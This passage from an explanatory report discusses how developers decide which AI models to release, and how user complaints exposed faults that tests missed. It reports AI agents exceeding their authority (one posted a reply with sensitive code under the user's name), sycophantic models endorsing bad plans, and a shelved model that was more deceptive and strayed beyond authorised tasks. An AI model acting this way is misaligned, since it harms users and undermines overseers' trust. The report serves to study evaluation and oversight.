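The composite does better on both averages because it uses each candidate's exact test result, while the minimum standard uses only whether the candidate passed. A minimum standard is useful because it limits the worst outcome. The composite still picks a model with above-average harm about 15% of the time, because enough popularity can make up for any amount of harm.

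Expert testers can object to harms that no test measures, and a developer can give them a veto. In the following invented case, each remedy would lead the developer to choose a different model. The win rate comes from an A/B test against the current model, and the failure rate is the share of bad plans that the candidate endorses.

| Candidate | Win rate | Failure rate | Expert testers | Win rate − 0.25 × failure rate |
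|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 12% | Object to constant praise | 55.0 |
| B | 55% | 4% | Object to flattery in long conversations | 54.0 |
| C | 52% | 3% | No objection | 51.3 |

The composite picks A. A minimum standard that allows at most 5% failures removes A and picks B. The veto removes both A and B, which leaves C. The composite's choice depends on a weight someone has to set. With any weight between 0.375 and 3 it would pick B, and with a higher one it would pick C. With a weight of 0.25, a candidate with a 66% win rate could endorse 40% of bad plans and still beat all three.

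Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows, with real models, that the method can change which one is chosen. The index combines four signals, and on 22 November Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led it by 107 points. On the Task Completion signal, which is based on users' approval of finished work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) was first and Fable 5.2 second. A buyer with a limit of $5 per task would have excluded both, since their median costs were $8.38 and $33.11, and would have chosen Gemini 4 Neon at $4.55.

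A separate standard matters partly because more capable models may not behave better. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes evidence for this from AuthorizationBench, a test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. They ran four models in 24 configurations on tasks that offered both an authorised and an unauthorised way to proceed. In one case behind the test, an agent had permission to consult a developer forum but posted a reply there under the user's name, including sensitive code. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. These rates had zero correlation with task completion. With only 24 configurations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4, but the result gives a developer no reason to expect the most capable agent to overstep less.

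A minimum standard also needs a large enough test. If a candidate fails 8 of 200 prompts, its measured failure rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. It would take about 2,000 prompts to show that a candidate with this rate is below 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has about a one in three chance of passing a 200-prompt test with a 5% limit, so if a developer submits five such models, at least one will probably pass.

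The value of a veto depends on how often the testers are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. In 100 updates, they would stop 7 faulty ones and 18 good ones. The veto is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about two and a half times as much harm as holding back a good one. The developer can reduce the harm of holding back good updates by treating an objection as a reason to delay the release and investigate.

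Lambert says developers find this difficult because they have perhaps hundreds of measurements before a release, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure over what they sense. He also says the withdrawn GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all conversations would have favoured it, and only a separate standard or a veto could have prevented its release.

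### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

Before the April 2025 update, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (made-up false statements), but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions could justify blocking it even when A/B tests looked good. This amounts to a minimum standard plus a veto, but OpenAI didn't say what results would pass, so outsiders can't tell how strict either is.

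The change was needed because models also misbehave without an attacker. SmarterArticles reports that in AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions, and in 17.6% of matched runs with malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them.

OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers aren't typical users, so their average rating would be a poor ranking criterion, but they can explain what bothers them.

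In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. In many cases, it says, "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that the product is useful.

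That policy sensibly drops the weaker of the two engagement measures. It still leaves an incentive to make a chatbot that people want but don't benefit from, since people return to such products too. Two months later an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users. Lambert had written in May 2025 that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs weren't thinking about retention at all. His claim and the memo can both be true, because the staff who train a model aren't the managers who set growth targets. OpenAI has also worked with more than 90 physicians to write criteria for judging long conversations, which gives it a standard that doesn't depend on what users like.

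In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Claude may let people rely on it if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, it can write code without teaching a programmer who wants only working code. This standard covers how the model behaves, not how it is evaluated, so it leaves open whether Anthropic may use retention to choose between two models that meet it.

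OpenAI applied a release condition in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that OpenAI will stop a major release over a model's behaviour. It would be stronger evidence that the company keeps its 2025 promise to overrule good results if users had also preferred the model in A/B tests.

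### Complaints that found what tests missed

Anthropic's record shows how useful complaints can be even when nobody uses them to rank models. In early August 2025 some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. The reports looked like normal variation at first, but by the end of the month they were frequent enough for Anthropic to investigate. In September it published Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run its models:

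- From 5 August the software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change on 29 August.
- From 25 August a configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- A change deployed around the same time triggered a compiler bug that could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

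Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Total user ratings would probably also have missed it at first. Suppose users normally click thumbs-down on 5 answers per 1,000 and are three times as likely to do so on an affected answer. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 5.08 per 1,000. By the formula for A/B tests, a developer would need about 12 million answers from before the fault began and as many from after to detect that rise reliably. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the rate rises to 6.6 per 1,000, and about 35,000 answers from each period are enough. But a single report can show that something is wrong, for example when a user sends in an English answer with a Thai word in the middle.

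The software also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average suggests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Contradictory complaints from different users can therefore be a clue to a fault like this, though Anthropic found at the time that they didn't point to a single cause.

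In spring 2026, three more changes made the coding agent worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The most serious was a bug introduced on 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but the software also deleted it on every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its choices. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

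The second change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it on 16 April. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines of the instructions. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The length limit may also have looked good in ordinary use, since many people like short answers.

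The third change involved a preference more than a fault. In March Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays sometimes made the product appear frozen. In its tests, the medium setting gave slightly less capable answers with much shorter waits. Users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. An evaluator might have concluded that they were satisfied, but they may never have thought about the setting. Anthropic acted on the complaints instead and reversed the change on 7 April. That may have been right, but the people who complained weren't a random sample of users.

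### From a complaint to a repeatable test

Anthropic credits users who sent reports through the product or posted reproducible examples online with enabling it to find the 2026 faults. Turning such a report into a test usually takes several steps. If the tenant complains about the wrong date in her letter, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Save the conversation with her permission, along with the model version, settings and time.
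2. Run the same prompt many times on the current and previous versions. If 12 of 200 letters have the wrong date with the new version and 2 of 200 with the old one, the problem is probably new.
3. Change one thing at a time to find the trigger. The error may appear only when the prompt contains two dates, for instance.
4. Write a rule that a program can apply, such as "the letter gives the breakdown date from the prompt", and check it against people's judgements.
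5. Add similar prompts with other names, dates and subjects. Include some in which the model should ask for a missing date, so that a fix doesn't teach it to invent one.
6. Run the test on every new version, and keep part of it out of the training data.

The second step matters because many faults are intermittent. One of the 2025 bugs could affect a prompt on one request and not on the next. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, 100 runs have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and 300 runs have a 95% chance.

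Anthropic followed this path when it added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The user's report was a diagnostic, and the test it inspired became a release condition, so catching the fault no longer depends on a complaint. Some faults require the company to change how it tests as well as add another prompt. After the 2026 problems, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It also said it would have more employees use the public version of the product, because an unrelated internal experiment had made the memory bug harder to reproduce.

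### Sessions in which nobody complains

A complaint can also give engineers access to evidence. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff may read conversations, especially those that users haven't reported as feedback. This is good for users, but it means a fault nobody reports is harder to investigate as well as harder to notice.

The Arena Alignment Index's AI judges now read sampled sessions in full, so the index doesn't depend on user complaints. When Arena launched the index in October, it reported that newer generations of models did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers.

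Good behaviour on this index reflects more than skill. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had both been among the leaders on alignment, but on the Coding Index of 22 November, the strongest setting of Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second and that of GPT-6.1 Sol ranked thirteenth, 139 points lower. The comparison is rough because the dates and tasks differ, but a buyer who looked only at the coding ranking would have had no reason to single out GPT-6.1 Sol.

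AI judges are also biased. Arena found that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do, which is a good reason to use judges from several labs. Arena also had AI agents test applications by operating them, since an agent can press a button that the user never tried. Training a model with only these checks as the reward raised its Arena score by 50 points, so in this case a reward that didn't come from users still produced work that users preferred.

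A developer can estimate how many faults remain by comparing complaints with an independent audit. Suppose users report 40 distinct faults, and reviewers who read a random sample of sessions find 30, of which 12 are among the 40. The reviewers found 30% of the faults that users reported. If they also found 30% of all faults, there are about 100 in total, and 42 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because faults obvious to users are usually obvious to reviewers too. Neither group is likely to find an error that shows only after the session, such as a letter that misses a legal deadline the user never mentioned. To find those, the developer would have to contact a random sample of users who did not complain some weeks later and ask how things turned out.
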